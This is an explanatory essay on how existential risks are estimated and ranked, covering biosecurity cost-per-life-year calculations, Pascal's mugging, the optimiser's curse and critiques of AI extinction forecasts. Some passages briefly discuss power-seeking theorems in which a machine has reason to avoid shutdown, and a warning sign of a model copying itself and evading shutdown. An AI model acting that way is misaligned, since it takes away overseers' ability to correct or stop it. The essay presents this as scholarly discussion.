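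For the second, they started with a study of research on dangerous pathogens, which put the yearly chance of an accidental pandemic from American laboratories at 0.002% to 0.1%. They doubled this to include deliberate misuse and multiplied it by four because they assumed three quarters of such research happens elsewhere. They assumed that 1 in 10,000 of the resulting pandemics would end in extinction or permanent collapse, a figure they called "somewhat arbitrary" and meant to be very conservative.

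The third estimate extrapolated from past attacks and wars, whose death tolls follow a power law. For chemical and biological terrorism, each tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack about three times rarer. If this pattern continues far beyond any attack on record, the share of attacks that kill more than 5 billion people is

(5 billion)^−0.5 = 0.000014

If there is one attack a year, and an attack that kills 5 billion people has a 10% chance of eventually leading to extinction, the risk of extinction is about 1 in 700,000 a year. A similar calculation for wars gave 1 in 2 million. The largest attack in the data killed a tiny fraction of 5 billion people, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the pattern holding for attacks far larger than any observed.

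They compared the cost of saving a year of life by reducing different biological threats, using the formula

cost per life-year = C / (N × L × R)

C is the money spent, N the expected number of such events in a century, L the years of life lost in each, and R the share of the risk that the money removes. For C they used $250 billion, their estimate of the cost of bringing the world's health systems up to basic international standards and keeping them there for a century. For R they assumed this spending would prevent 20% of the harm from ordinary attacks but only 1% of the extinction risk, because anyone who built an extinction-level weapon would probably design it to defeat medical defences. For L they used 10^16 years, or roughly 10 billion people living for another 1.6 million years.

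| Basis of the estimate | Extinction risk per century | Cost per life-year, counting future generations | Cost per life-year with a 5% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 survey | 0.05% to 2% | $0.13 to $5 | $1,300 to $52,000 |
| Research on dangerous pathogens | 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 | $330,000 to $16 million |
| Power law | 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 | $190,000 to $500,000 |

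By comparison, reducing attacks that kill 10,000 to 100,000 people would cost $250,000 to $2.5 million per life-year. Even on the least favourable estimate, reducing extinction risk would cost less than a hundredth as much. The risk estimates in the table differ by a factor of more than 10,000, but if future generations count, reducing extinction risk ranks above reducing these smaller attacks on all of them.

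The last column is for policymakers who care mostly about people alive now. It uses a 5% discount rate, which values a benefit next year at about 5% less than the same benefit this year, so benefits in the distant future count for almost nothing. Millett and Snyder-Beattie note that rich countries usually consider a health treatment reasonable if it costs less than $100,000 per additional year of healthy life. Reducing extinction risk meets that threshold only under the survey estimate. They acknowledge that ordinary healthcare is a better use of the money under the other two estimates.

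Their figures imply that the break-even risk at this discount rate is about 0.03% per century. The persuasion tournament's forecasts for pathogens were 0.012% from superforecasters and about 1% from experts. Treated as risks per century, these give costs of about $220,000 and $2,600 per life-year, so only the experts' forecast passes the $100,000 test. If future generations count in full, the costs fall to about $21 and 25 cents, and both forecasts pass easily. The choice of forecast therefore determines whether the spending is worthwhile for a health minister with a short horizon, but not for someone who gives future people equal weight.

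The 1% figure for R needs as much scrutiny as the risk estimates, because there is no data on what would stop an extinction-level weapon. If better health systems removed only 0.001% of the extinction risk, the worst figure in the pathogen row would rise from $1,600 to $1.6 million even without discounting, and the advantage over ordinary biosecurity would disappear.

Because their estimates were so uncertain, Millett and Snyder-Beattie wanted more research before anyone spent large sums based on them. They didn't recommend moving all health spending to existential risk, and pointed out that eradicating smallpox cost less than $300 million and probably saved millions of lives. They also suggested strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention, whose support unit had three staff and cost less than $1 million a year. The equivalent organisation for chemical weapons had a budget of about $77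 million. *Global Catastrophic Biological Risk* (2017), the Future of Humanity Institute's programme for an event at the convention's meeting in Geneva that December, lists Snyder-Beattie as presenting the paper.

### Twelve risks with "infinite" impact

The Global Challenges Foundation and FHI made a broader attempt to list priorities in *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015). Pamlin and Armstrong selected hazards that could have what they called infinite impact, meaning the end of human life or a collapse into great suffering with no recovery. The twelve included nuclear war, extreme climate change, synthetic biology, AI, bad global governance and "unknown consequences".

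They collected candidates from the academic literature and from organisations that work on global risks. They left out hazards with limited impact, such as tsunamis, and hazards that nobody can do anything about, such as nearby gamma-ray bursts. Participants at two workshops in January 2014, one at FHI and one at the reinsurer Munich Re in London, discussed the selection. They removed nothing and added one item, the collapse of the global system.

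The report also gave rough probabilities, which Pamlin and Armstrong called "placeholder estimates". They planned to replace these with better ones from expert elicitation, fault trees and simulations. They said they wanted to inspire action and dialogue and get people to use risk assessment more widely. Placeholders may be good enough for that, but they are a weak basis for ranking the risks. If readers can't retrace how someone arrived at a probability, they can't tell which mistakes would change a risk's rank. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's 1 in 10,000 was no better supported, but anyone can replace it and see how the result changes.

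The word "infinite" causes a separate problem, because any positive probability multiplied by an infinite impact is infinite. A 10% risk and a one-in-a-billion risk would then be equally bad, and halving either would leave its expected impact unchanged. To rank the twelve risks, a reader has to give the end of civilisation some finite value or compare the probabilities alone. Comparing probabilities alone works only if every risk costs about the same to reduce.

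### Pascal's mugging

Very large finite values can also lead to absurd decisions. In the thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for $10 and promises to use magical powers to give people a trillion extra years of happy life. If the victim thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the promise is true, the expected benefit is 1,000 years of life for $10. If the victim is more sceptical, the stranger can promise more. Anyone who strictly follows expected value should hand over the money, which almost everyone considers ridiculous.

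Defenders of work on existential risk usually answer that their probabilities are far higher than one in a billion. A chance of catastrophe near Ord's 1 in 6, or even the superforecasters' 1%, is comparable to risks that people routinely insure against.

This is a good reply for a government but a weaker one for an individual donor, because a donor's effect on the risk is much smaller than the risk itself. On Millett and Snyder-Beattie's most favourable estimate, spending $250 billion would cut a 2% chance of extinction by 1% of its value, or 0.02 percentage points. A $1,000 share of that spending would cut it by less than one in a trillion. The formula converts this into 8,000 years of life because it multiplies the tiny probability by 10^16.

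Her situation still differs from the mugging, because the mugger has no plausible way to keep his promise. She is contributing to a large joint effort that could plausibly have an effect, just as a voter contributes to an election despite having little chance of deciding it.

Another reply is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, but people can divide almost any risk into pieces that fall below it. If a thousand factories each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, each owner could ignore the danger, though together they create a risk of 1 in 1,000. A third option is to cap how much any outcome can be worth, which stops the mugger from raising his offer forever. But then, beyond some point, saving more lives counts for almost nothing. Sandberg says the puzzle has obvious implications for whether it is rational to investigate exotic risks, and every solution to it has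 awkward results.

### The optimiser's curse

A funder who compares many causes and chooses the one with the highest estimate will usually be disappointed, a problem known as the optimiser's curse. Suppose ten charities each do 100 units of good, and an analyst's estimates are typically off by 50 in either direction. The highest estimate will be about 177 on average, though that charity is no better than the others. Errors tend to cancel out across all ten estimates, but the highest one is usually too high because overestimated charities are more likely to come out on top.

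The remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior for how good such projects usually are, and to trust the estimate less when it is noisy. Suppose the typical project is worth 1 unit and most are within a factor of ten of that. Project A is a well-studied health programme with an estimated value of 100, probably correct to within a factor of two. Project B, which reduces a speculative risk, has an estimated value of 100,000, but that could easily be wrong by a factor of 100.

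If values and errors both follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, Bayes' rule gives A an expected value of about 85 and reduces B's to about 83, eliminating B's thousandfold lead. Adding more speculative projects would make the problem worse, since one of them would probably get a wildly favourable estimate by chance.

The result depends on the shape of the prior. A bell curve makes a project worth 100,000 units almost impossible, so the calculation attributes a very high estimate to error. If importance is heavy-tailed, as Sandberg believes, a few such projects exist, and a high estimate deserves more trust.

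When Cotton-Barratt extended his model from single problems to whole research fields, he made a different assumption, that no one discovery is much more valuable than the next. Returns to a field are smooth only if this is true, and he recommended the single-problem model for fields where it isn't. Nobody has good data on how the value of existential risk projects is distributed, so a funder can't easily tell how much to discount the most exciting estimate.

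The optimizer's curse is a weaker objection to "Astronomical Waste", because Bostrom didn't search through many noisy estimates of how long galaxies last and pick the highest. It is a much stronger objection to claims that a particular project lowers existential risk, because many projects compete for funding and nobody can measure their effects.

### Considerations that reverse a ranking

Order-of-magnitude reasoning protects against errors in size but not in direction. A crucial consideration is a fact or argument that, if accepted, would overturn the ranking of the available actions. Sandberg compares finding one to discovering that you have been holding a map upside down, and says that much of FHI's work on long-term strategy was a search for them.

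The first half of "Astronomical Waste" seems to show that faster technology is the most valuable goal in the world, but the second half shows that safety matters far more. Someone who had read only the first half might have devoted her career to speeding up a dangerous technology. The added danger of waiting could reverse the advice again in a particular case, and there may be further arguments nobody has thought of.

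A little arithmetic shows how unstable this can be. Let an action be worth a million units if it helps and minus a million if it backfires. With a 51% chance of helping, its expected value is

0.51 × 1,000,000 − 0.49 × 1,000,000 = 20,000

With a 49% chance, the expected value is −20,000. A change of two percentage points in the estimated probability turns the action from one of the best available into one of the worst. An ordinary charity with a reliable value of 100 would stay at 100.

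Calculations about the far future can be useful even when an adviser is unsure whether an action helps or harms, though some people conclude that they are useless. An adviser who is 80% sure that an action helps should still put its value at 600,000, so a moderate chance of being wrong isn't enough to change the ranking. The problem is serious only when the arguments on both sides are close to balanced. It then makes sense to fund more research first, or to choose actions that keep options open, such as a pause that people can later end. Neither is certain to be safe, since research and pauses also have side effects.

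### When high risk makes safety less valuable

The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that people who believe existential risk is very high should often value reducing it less than they do, because saving humanity from one catastrophe achieves little if another soon follows.

Suppose the risk of extinction is r in every century, and each century that humanity survives has value v. If people get through the present century, they can expect 1/r centuries in all, counting this one, worth v/r. With r at 1 in 6, that is six centuries. Now suppose a project removes a share f of this century's risk and has no effect on later ones. It adds f × r to the chance of getting through the century, so its value is

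f × r × v/r = f × v

Even a project that removed all of this century's risk would therefore be worth only one century of civilisation. For an optimist who puts the risk at 1%, cutting it by one percentage point removes all of it and so is worth the whole century. For a pessimist who puts the risk at 1 in 6, the same cut is worth 0.06 centuries, or six years. Bostrom valued it at over 10 million years because he assumed that a civilisation that avoided disaster would last about as long as the galaxies.

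The same change weakens the biosecurity calculation. With a constant risk of 1 in 6 per century and 10 billion people, extinction would eliminate 6 × 10^12 years of life, about 1,700 times fewer than the 10^16 that Millett and Snyder-Beattie used. Without discounting, the cost per life-year rises to between $210 and $8,300 on the survey estimate, between $30,000 and $83,000 on the power law, and between $52,000 and $2.6 million on the pathogen estimate. Most of these figures still compare well with ordinary biosecurity, but no longer by the huge margin that made the ranking safe against errors.

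The usual reply is that the present is an unusually dangerous period, and that the risk will fall once humanity has learned to control its new technologies. If the risk is 1 in 6 this century but 1 in 10,000 in each later one, survivors can expect about 10,000 more centuries, so cutting this century's risk by one percentage point adds about 100 centuries in expectation. The benefit is this large only if the danger ends soon. If the risk stays at 1 in 6 for another 20 centuries, the chance of surviving them is only 2.6%, and the same cut adds less than three centuries.

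Thorstad's objection therefore shows that nobody can consistently claim both that the risk will stay high and that the future is astronomically valuable, but not that reducing risk is a poor use of money. Ord avoids the contradiction because he expects the risk to fall after this century, but his case for priority then needs evidence for that expectation as well as for the present risk. To make a future of a million years likely, the risk would have to fall below about 1 in 10,000 per century and stay there, and no one has a record from which to estimate whether it will.

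One can also argue for prevention without appealing to the distant future. *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes* uses standard cost-benefit analysis to argue that the United States should spend more on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters that would kill at least 5 billion people. For example, a government might be willing to spend $10 million to save one life. If a catastrophe would kill 200 million of its citizens, reducing the probability by 0.1 percentage points would save 200,000 lives on average, worth $2 trillion. Even if the reduction were a hundred times smaller, the government could justify spending $20 billion.

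## Whether probabilities that cannot be checked should guide decisions

A government that spends $20 billion because of a forecast of human extinction should be able to tell taxpayers where the forecast came from. Beard and colleagues reviewed estimates for 13 kinds of hazard in 2020 and found that they were often somebody's opinion. They also rated ten methods of producing such estimates, including two that nobody had yet applied to existential risk.

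### How the reviewers rated the methods

The methods are rated on four criteria. A rigorous method makes good use of the little evidence there is. One that handles uncertainty well lets people say how unsure they are and helps them correct their biases. An accessible method is one that a small research group can use, and a useful method gives results that help people choose policies and explain them. The table shows the ratings for methods other than simple models, fault trees and Bayesian networks.

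| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely analytical arguments, such as the doomsday argument | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Averages of expert opinion | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Weighted averages, such as Cooke's method | Low to medium | Low | Low | Low |
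| Guided elicitation, such as Delphi | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

The reviewers based these ratings on informal judgement and were less sure of some than of others. Nobody could measure how often each method gives the right probability of extinction.

The highest ratings went to adapting a large model built for another purpose. For example, researchers have used climate models to study catastrophic warming, and influenza models to study what a virus like that of 1918 would do today. But catastrophes are at the edge of what these models were designed to represent, so if a few simulations end in disaster, experts may disagree about whether they are a warning or a fault in the model.

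An earlier review, by the risk researchers Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel in 2013, covered some of the same methods. In one, the forecaster imagines a way for humanity to die out, asks how typical that story is of all possible futures, and repeats this until she can think of no more. She then estimates what share of futures end in extinction. Tonn and Stiefel also wanted a panel of experts to see the results of every method before giving an overall judgement. Beard and colleagues objected that this would blend quite different ways of looking at the risk. It would also make it harder to use one method to check another, since the panel's answer would already depend on all of them.

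Beard and colleagues were most critical of how researchers use the methods. For instance, existential risk researchers often cite one estimate of how frequently supervolcanoes erupt, although many volcanologists consider it pessimistic and most other estimates are lower. Beard and colleagues thought poor practice came mainly from researchers' concern for their reputations. Researchers who admit to great uncertainty look less credible, and those who explain their reasoning make it easier for others to find mistakes in it.

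### Probability depends on severity

Baum replied to the review in a 2020 paper, which GCRI summarises on its website. He pointed out that the probability of an existential catastrophe depends on how bad an event has to be to count as one. Beard and colleagues had set the threshold at the collapse of civilisation, while other researchers use extinction. Whatever the threshold, the estimate has two parts:

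P(existential catastrophe) = P(event) × P(harm reaches the threshold, given the event)

For nuclear war, the first part is about crises, false alarms and leaders, and the second is about whether survivors could grow food and keep some kind of society going. A specialist in missiles may know very little about farming after a war.

A ranking of risks by probability means little unless it states the threshold of harm. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters rated nuclear weapons more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe but less likely to cause extinction. The order reverses because, by their medians, about one nuclear catastrophe in 54 would end in extinction, compared with about one AI catastrophe in six.

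Baum also noticed that the methods rated highest for quality tended to be the hardest to use. This is broadly true of the table, although weighted averages are both hard to use and poorly rated. Some improvements take little effort, however. Beard and colleagues thought that writing down one's assumptions might even make it easier to reach a judgement.

Baum argued that analysts often don't need a probability. If an action reduces a risk and has no drawbacks, it is worth taking whether the risk is large or small. Decision-makers may also care less about the final number than about what they learn from the analysis, such as which safeguard is most likely to fail.

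### The case against AI extinction probabilities

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more sweeping objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They accepted that such forecasts may be worthwhile as academic work or for private companies, but thought governments should not base policy on them.

Part of their argument is that a government in a liberal democracy shouldn't impose restrictions because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. Restricting the open release of AI models, for example, leaves people who would have benefited from them worse off. A forecaster whose probability supports the policy therefore has to be able to convince a sceptic. Someone who gives odds on a horse race doesn't have to explain them, because people are free to ignore them.

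Narayanan and Kapoor saw only three ways for a forecaster to justify a probability. She could point to similar past events, derive the number from a trusted model, or show that her own judgement has been reliable. They argued that all three fail for extinction from AI.

A probability is harder to estimate when there are no comparable events. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and the choice of which drivers count as similar changes the estimate by perhaps only 20%. A country's exit from the euro is harder to classify because it could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from a treaty or a forced change of currency. Extinction from AI is even less like anything on record. People have compared it to the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but Narayanan and Kapoor thought none of these was evidence about whether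 anyone will build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it.

They conceded that the difference is one of degree, which leaves room for a reply. Nuclear war between great powers has no close precedent either, but governments have to judge how likely it is. Forecasters can also look for cases comparable to parts of the problem, such as how quickly regulators respond to industrial accidents. Anyone who calls the risk negligible is probably relying on a comparison too, perhaps with earlier technologies that people feared and survived.

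These replies show that past events are relevant to estimating a probability, but not that they are enough to determine it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week study, the sceptics and the concerned group relied on different past cases, and their estimates still differed by a factor of more than 100 at the end. A minister who wanted to use either group's estimate would have to defend its choice of past cases.

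Narayanan and Kapoor allowed an exception for asteroids. Scientists have a record of past impacts, and they used data from nuclear tests to work out how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests. There is no comparable evidence or trusted model for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power a human-level machine would need by assuming that it must match the brain, but even a correct estimate wouldn't show whether people would lose control of the machine.

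Carlsmith's six premises are one possible answer, but their probabilities are his own judgements. If a critic disagrees with one of those probabilities, there are no observations comparable to the record of impacts that would oblige her to change her mind.

Other researchers have tried to prove mathematically that machines with many different goals would seek power. In a simple version of the idea, a machine can either shut down or stay on and later choose among nine other outcomes. If each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be the best one for its goal, the machine has a reason to stay on in nine cases out of ten.

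Thorstad argued in *What power seeking theorems do not show* that such theorems fail to establish what the argument for catastrophe needs, partly because engineers don't choose a machine's goals at random. Thorstad has pointed out elsewhere that something can stand to gain from power without being disposed to take it. Most people would be better placed to achieve their goals if they controlled everyone else's resources, but very few try to disempower humanity. This is a good objection to treating the theorems as proof, but a weaker one to Carlsmith, who gave only a 40% probability to the premise that safe systems would be much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones.

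Narayanan and Kapoor added that even a good model can't be used to calculate the chance that it is itself wrong. That is also true of the asteroid model, and Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg showed that the possibility of error matters much less when the reported risk is several percent. The lack of a theory behind the AI estimates is a better reason to distrust them.

Forecasters who have neither comparable cases nor a model also lack a relevant track record that would give people reason to trust them. The tournament recruited people with good records, and their answers differed widely. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Three quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor read the written explanations and found the same sort of speculation that anyone might offer about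 superintelligent machines.

Narayanan and Kapoor argued that no scoring system could identify a forecaster who exaggerates small risks. They imagined two people who know the true probability of every event they forecast. One always reports it, and the other does too unless it is below 1%, in which case she reports 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their forecasts differ for only one event in a hundred, and by less than a percentage point. Narayanan and Kapoor calculated that it would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the first forecaster was better under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

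The size of those figures comes from mixing rare events with ordinary ones. An organiser could ask only about rare events. Suppose the cautious forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 1,000 unrelated events whose true probability is one in a million. Her forecasts imply that about ten of them will happen, and that the chance of none happening is 1 in 23,000. If none happens, it will be obvious that her numbers are too high. Exaggeration can therefore be detected in principle, though telling a 1 in 10,000 risk from a one-in-a-million risk in this way would take tens of thousands of events. And someone with an excellent record on floods and plane crashes might still be wrong about AI.

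This last difficulty is the strongest part of their argument, and nobody has resolved it. In 2024 they trusted the superforecasters more than the AI experts, because past research had found that training in forecasting matters more than knowledge of a subject. But on the tournament questions that have since been resolved, the experts predicted AI progress better. That makes it harder to dismiss the experts' higher estimates of extinction risk by saying they are worse forecasters, but it doesn't show that those estimates are right.

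### Reasons to expect exaggeration

Narayanan and Kapoor gave several reasons to think the estimates are too high. They pointed out that self-selection affects surveys of AI researchers, and that a high estimate can be a way to show commitment within the AI safety community. Some forecasters also belong to the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI.

They also distrusted the scoring rules. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty, so they concluded that someone with a wide range of estimates should report the higher end. As they acknowledged in a note, the rule doesn't quite reward this. A forecaster who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01% gets the best expected score by reporting the average, 0.505%. That is far above the lower figure, but it is the correct probability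 given her beliefs, so she isn't exaggerating.

They deliberately left out reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they found these less persuasive and argued that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom. Their list therefore covers only one side, and can't show whether forecasters overestimate or underestimate the risk overall.

### Decisions that cannot wait

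The philosopher Huw Price, one of CSER's founders, put the burden of proof on those who would dismiss a risk. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) responds to a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. Price argued that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it.

Price borrowed a comparison from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms and criminal courts both make decisions under uncertainty, but they guard against different mistakes. An emergency room treats many people for suspected heart attacks who turn out to be fine, because missing a real one could be fatal. A criminal court lets some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is so bad.

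Much of the disagreement about AI forecasts is about how much evidence regulators need before they act. Narayanan and Kapoor treat a regulator like a judge, who needs good evidence before restricting anyone, while Price treats her like a doctor, who has to act on a suspicion. More accurate forecasts would not settle this, because people who agree on the probability of a harm can still disagree about whether it is worse to impose an unnecessary restriction or to fail to prevent the harm.

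His main example was the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. The day before, engineers at the company that supplied its booster rockets warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals fail. Their managers at first agreed to recommend a delay, then overruled them under pressure from NASA. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but the engineers the physicist Richard Feynman later questioned estimated the risk at about 1 in 100.

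The engineers had no large statistical trials to back their warning. Price used this to answer people who say AI probabilities are too subjective. He argued that most risk management depends on imprecise and disputed judgements, and that "there is no alternative to working with these rough materials" when a choice is unavoidable. A government that ignores the forecasts and does nothing has also made a choice, which will be wrong if the risk is high.

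The comparison has limits, as Price acknowledged. The *Challenger* engineers were worried about a part they had designed, while nobody has yet built the machines that worry AI researchers. Postponing a launch until warmer weather is also a small sacrifice compared with seven lives, and precautions that require larger sacrifices need more accurate probabilities to justify them.

Price suggested the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one per 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the whole species. With 8 billion people alive, a risk at that limit would amount to 800 expected deaths. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% is 38,000 times higher. A government that accepted the standard would therefore have to take the risk seriously even if the superforecasters, the most sceptical large group in the tournament, had overestimated it a thousandfold.

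That is a good argument against ignoring the subject, but it doesn't show what a government should do. Narayanan and Kapoor also wanted governments to act. They rejected restrictions on AI development because they expected these to increase the risk, and if that is possible, Price's rule applies to the restrictions too. One of their readers replied that if nobody can estimate the risk from AI, it is hard to be confident that restricting AI would increase it.

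### Who chooses what counts as a catastrophe

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Zoe Cremer of FHI and Luke Kemp of CSER criticised their own field for a different reason. They argued that a small group had built its own values into the definition of the risk. Cremer and Kemp called this group's outlook the techno-utopian approach. It combines the hope that people will become something better than human, the utilitarian view that more happy lives are always better, and the belief that the far future should often take priority over the present.

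Bostrom defined an existential catastrophe as humanity's permanent failure to reach technological maturity. Cremer and Kemp pointed out that a billion years of peaceful and equal life with today's technology would therefore count as one, along with extinction in a nuclear war. They thought most people would find this strange. In a survey they cited, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism.

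Ord's definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, looks more neutral. He wants humanity to make itself safe first and then take its time deciding what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp replied that nobody can identify the threats to our potential without some idea of what that potential is. They added that vague definitions make estimates impossible to reproduce. If a catastrophe must destroy a large part of our potential to count, two analysts need to agree on how large before they can compare their estimates.

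The definitions matter because the field has political influence. By 2021 the term "existential risk" had appeared in a report by the UN Secretary-General, and Britain's prime minister had cited Ord. Cremer and Kemp worried that leaders could use the threat of extinction to justify emergency powers. They noted that Bostrom had discussed worldwide surveillance as protection against technologies that could destroy civilisation. Such surveillance could itself produce the permanent tyranny that existential risk researchers fear.

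One reply is that it is fine for a small community to specialise in a problem that others neglect, as long as people with other values work on other problems. This is reasonable for research, but less so when the community advises governments on measures that affect everyone.

Another reply is that the objection doesn't apply to every estimate. The tournament defined extinction as a population below 5,000, and people can accept that definition whatever they think about space settlement. Cremer and Kemp similarly wanted researchers to study the chance of extinction separately from the ethics of extinction and from the question of which futures are good. Following their advice would mean giving up a single total like Ord's 1 in 6, which depends on all three.

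They also objected that researchers usually take one hazard at a time and ask whether it could kill everyone, although real disasters interact. Spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet might look fairly safe on its own. But if a nuclear war stopped the spraying, the planet would warm very quickly while the survivors were trying to recover. An estimate for either hazard alone would leave this out, and a fault tree or Bayesian network would include it only if the analyst had thought of it.

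Cremer and Kemp proposed putting policy recommendations to assemblies of ordinary citizens. They cited theoretical work in which diverse groups solve problems better than groups of more able but similar people. This may not extend to forecasting, since a sample of the educated public in the tournament did much worse than the experts and the superforecasters on questions that have resolved. Citizens have a stronger claim to decide which risks are worth taking, because that is partly a question of values and nobody has a track record on those.

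### Estimates with little published support

Thorstad has argued in a series of blog posts that many published estimates of existential risk are exaggerated. His first case was Ord's figure of 1 in 1,000 for climate change, and he thought the true risk was much lower. More generally, authors often discuss a hazard at length and then state a probability without showing how they derived it from the discussion. Beard and colleagues found this in estimates for both climate change and asteroid impacts.

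One defence of Ord is that his figure covers the permanent collapse of civilisation as well as extinction. Civilisation might never recover if, for example, the survivors had no easily reached coal to start a second industrial revolution. A critic who shows that warming is very unlikely to kill everyone has therefore answered only part of the claim.

Cremer and Kemp made nearly the opposite complaint about climate change. They thought the field gave it too little priority compared with AI, even though scientists know far more about it. They thought this happened because it is easier to imagine a complete story of extinction for a machine that doesn't exist. Ord called the case for existential risk from AI the most speculative in his book, and he also gave AI by far his highest estimate of risk.

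Weak support for a probability is a reason to be less sure of it, but not necessarily to lower it. If an author puts a risk at 1 in 1,000 and shows no working, the true figure might be 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. A reader should lower her estimate only if she started from a lower prior or has evidence that authors in the field tend to overestimate risks. Thorstad can reasonably argue for a lower prior, since most predicted disasters don't happen. But he then needs to defend comparing these risks to past predictions, just as Ord needs to defend his number.

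### Ranges and confidence ratings

A forecaster can give a range instead of a single number, and philosophers call such a range an imprecise probability. For example, if the evidence supports survival at 30% and extinction at 10%, one interpretation is that the probability of extinction is between 10% and 70%.

A range that reflects the real uncertainty can be too wide to guide a decision. Beard and colleagues report that the geophysicist Jeffrey Love compared his estimate of how often extreme solar storms strike the Earth with another researcher's, and concluded that the probability was "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely". A minister can still go ahead with a policy if every probability in the range justifies it. If only the upper half does, she needs another rule, such as preparing for the worst plausible case, and her choice of rule will often determine whether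 she adopts the policy.

She could also ask for a separate statement of how good the evidence is. Reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, use words like "likely" to describe probabilities and separate confidence ratings to show how much evidence there is and how far experts agree about it. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, had already recommended confidence measures for existential risk.

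Ord's table shows why confidence ratings would be useful. A column for them could have read "high" for asteroids and "low" for AI. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, an online post, quotes his warning that the numbers are neither precise nor completely objective, but people don't always remember such warnings. According to Cremer and Kemp, journalists repeatedly misreported his 1 in 6 as the chance of extinction.

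Someone who has to decide today and whose best estimate of a risk is 10% should act on that figure, however little evidence she has. A low confidence rating doesn't make the risk smaller. The rating matters when she can wait or pay for research, because an estimate based on little evidence is more likely to change.

### Warning signs

Governments can also decide in advance what evidence would make them act. Beard and colleagues suggested prediction markets on near misses, such as a large asteroid passing closer than the Moon or a terrorist group setting off a nuclear weapon. Traders could collect their winnings after either event.

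Narayanan and Kapoor accepted forecasts of AI milestones, on which people can build up a relevant record, but worried that the milestones may not mean much. In 2024 more than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match humans by 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast, but only because the question defined success as passing exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They preferred forecasts of changes in the labour market or in military spending on AI, although these are harder to define.

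A warning sign can be useful even if it would barely narrow the disagreement about extinction, as was true of those in the eight-week study. Sceptics and worriers could still agree that a model able to copy itself and avoid being shut down should trigger an inspection. The approach fails if a disaster comes without warning, or if a government sees the sign and decides not to act.

### Policies that suit many estimates

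Narayanan and Kapoor recommended policies that fit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. To illustrate with invented figures, a country of 200 million people values each life at $10 million, so extinction would cost it $2,000 trillion. A monitoring programme would cost $20 billion and remove 1% of the extinction risk from AI, while a long halt to AI development would cost $20 trillion and remove half of that risk.

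| Chance of extinction from AI | Net benefit of monitoring | Net benefit of a halt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | −$18 billion | −$19.9 trillion |
| 0.38% (superforecasters' median) | $56 billion | −$16.2 trillion |
| 3% (AI experts' median) | $580 billion | $10 trillion |
| 12% (upper quartile of AI experts) | $2.4 trillion | $100 trillion |

Monitoring is worthwhile if the risk is above 0.1%, so the superforecasters and the experts should both support it even though their estimates differ eightfold. A halt is worthwhile only if the risk is above 2%, so they should disagree about it. This fits Baum's view that analysts need a number only when it would change the decision.

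A policy that does reasonably well under every estimate may still be far from the best one under the estimate that turns out to be right. Monitoring, the cautious policy, can never lose more than $20 billion, but if the risk is really 12%, a country that only monitors gives up nearly $98 trillion compared with a halt. The reader who told Narayanan and Kapoor that uncertainty cuts both ways made a similar point, asking whether a policy shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high.

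The table uses assumed values for how much of the risk each policy removes, and there is even less evidence for these than for the risk itself. Another reader pointed out that most AI forecasts don't separate the risk from the effect of efforts to reduce it. For an asteroid, the baseline is clearly what would happen if nobody tried to deflect it. AI has no such baseline because companies work on making their systems controllable anyway, since customers want products that follow instructions. It is therefore unclear how much safety work is already factored into a forecast of 3%.

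Researchers can deal with part of this problem by asking forecasters about policies directly, as Karger, Monrad and colleagues did for Covid-19. For AI, researchers could ask how likely extinction is if a particular law passes and how likely it is if the law fails. Nobody could check those answers either, but a government deciding whether to pass the law needs to know the difference between them more than the total risk.
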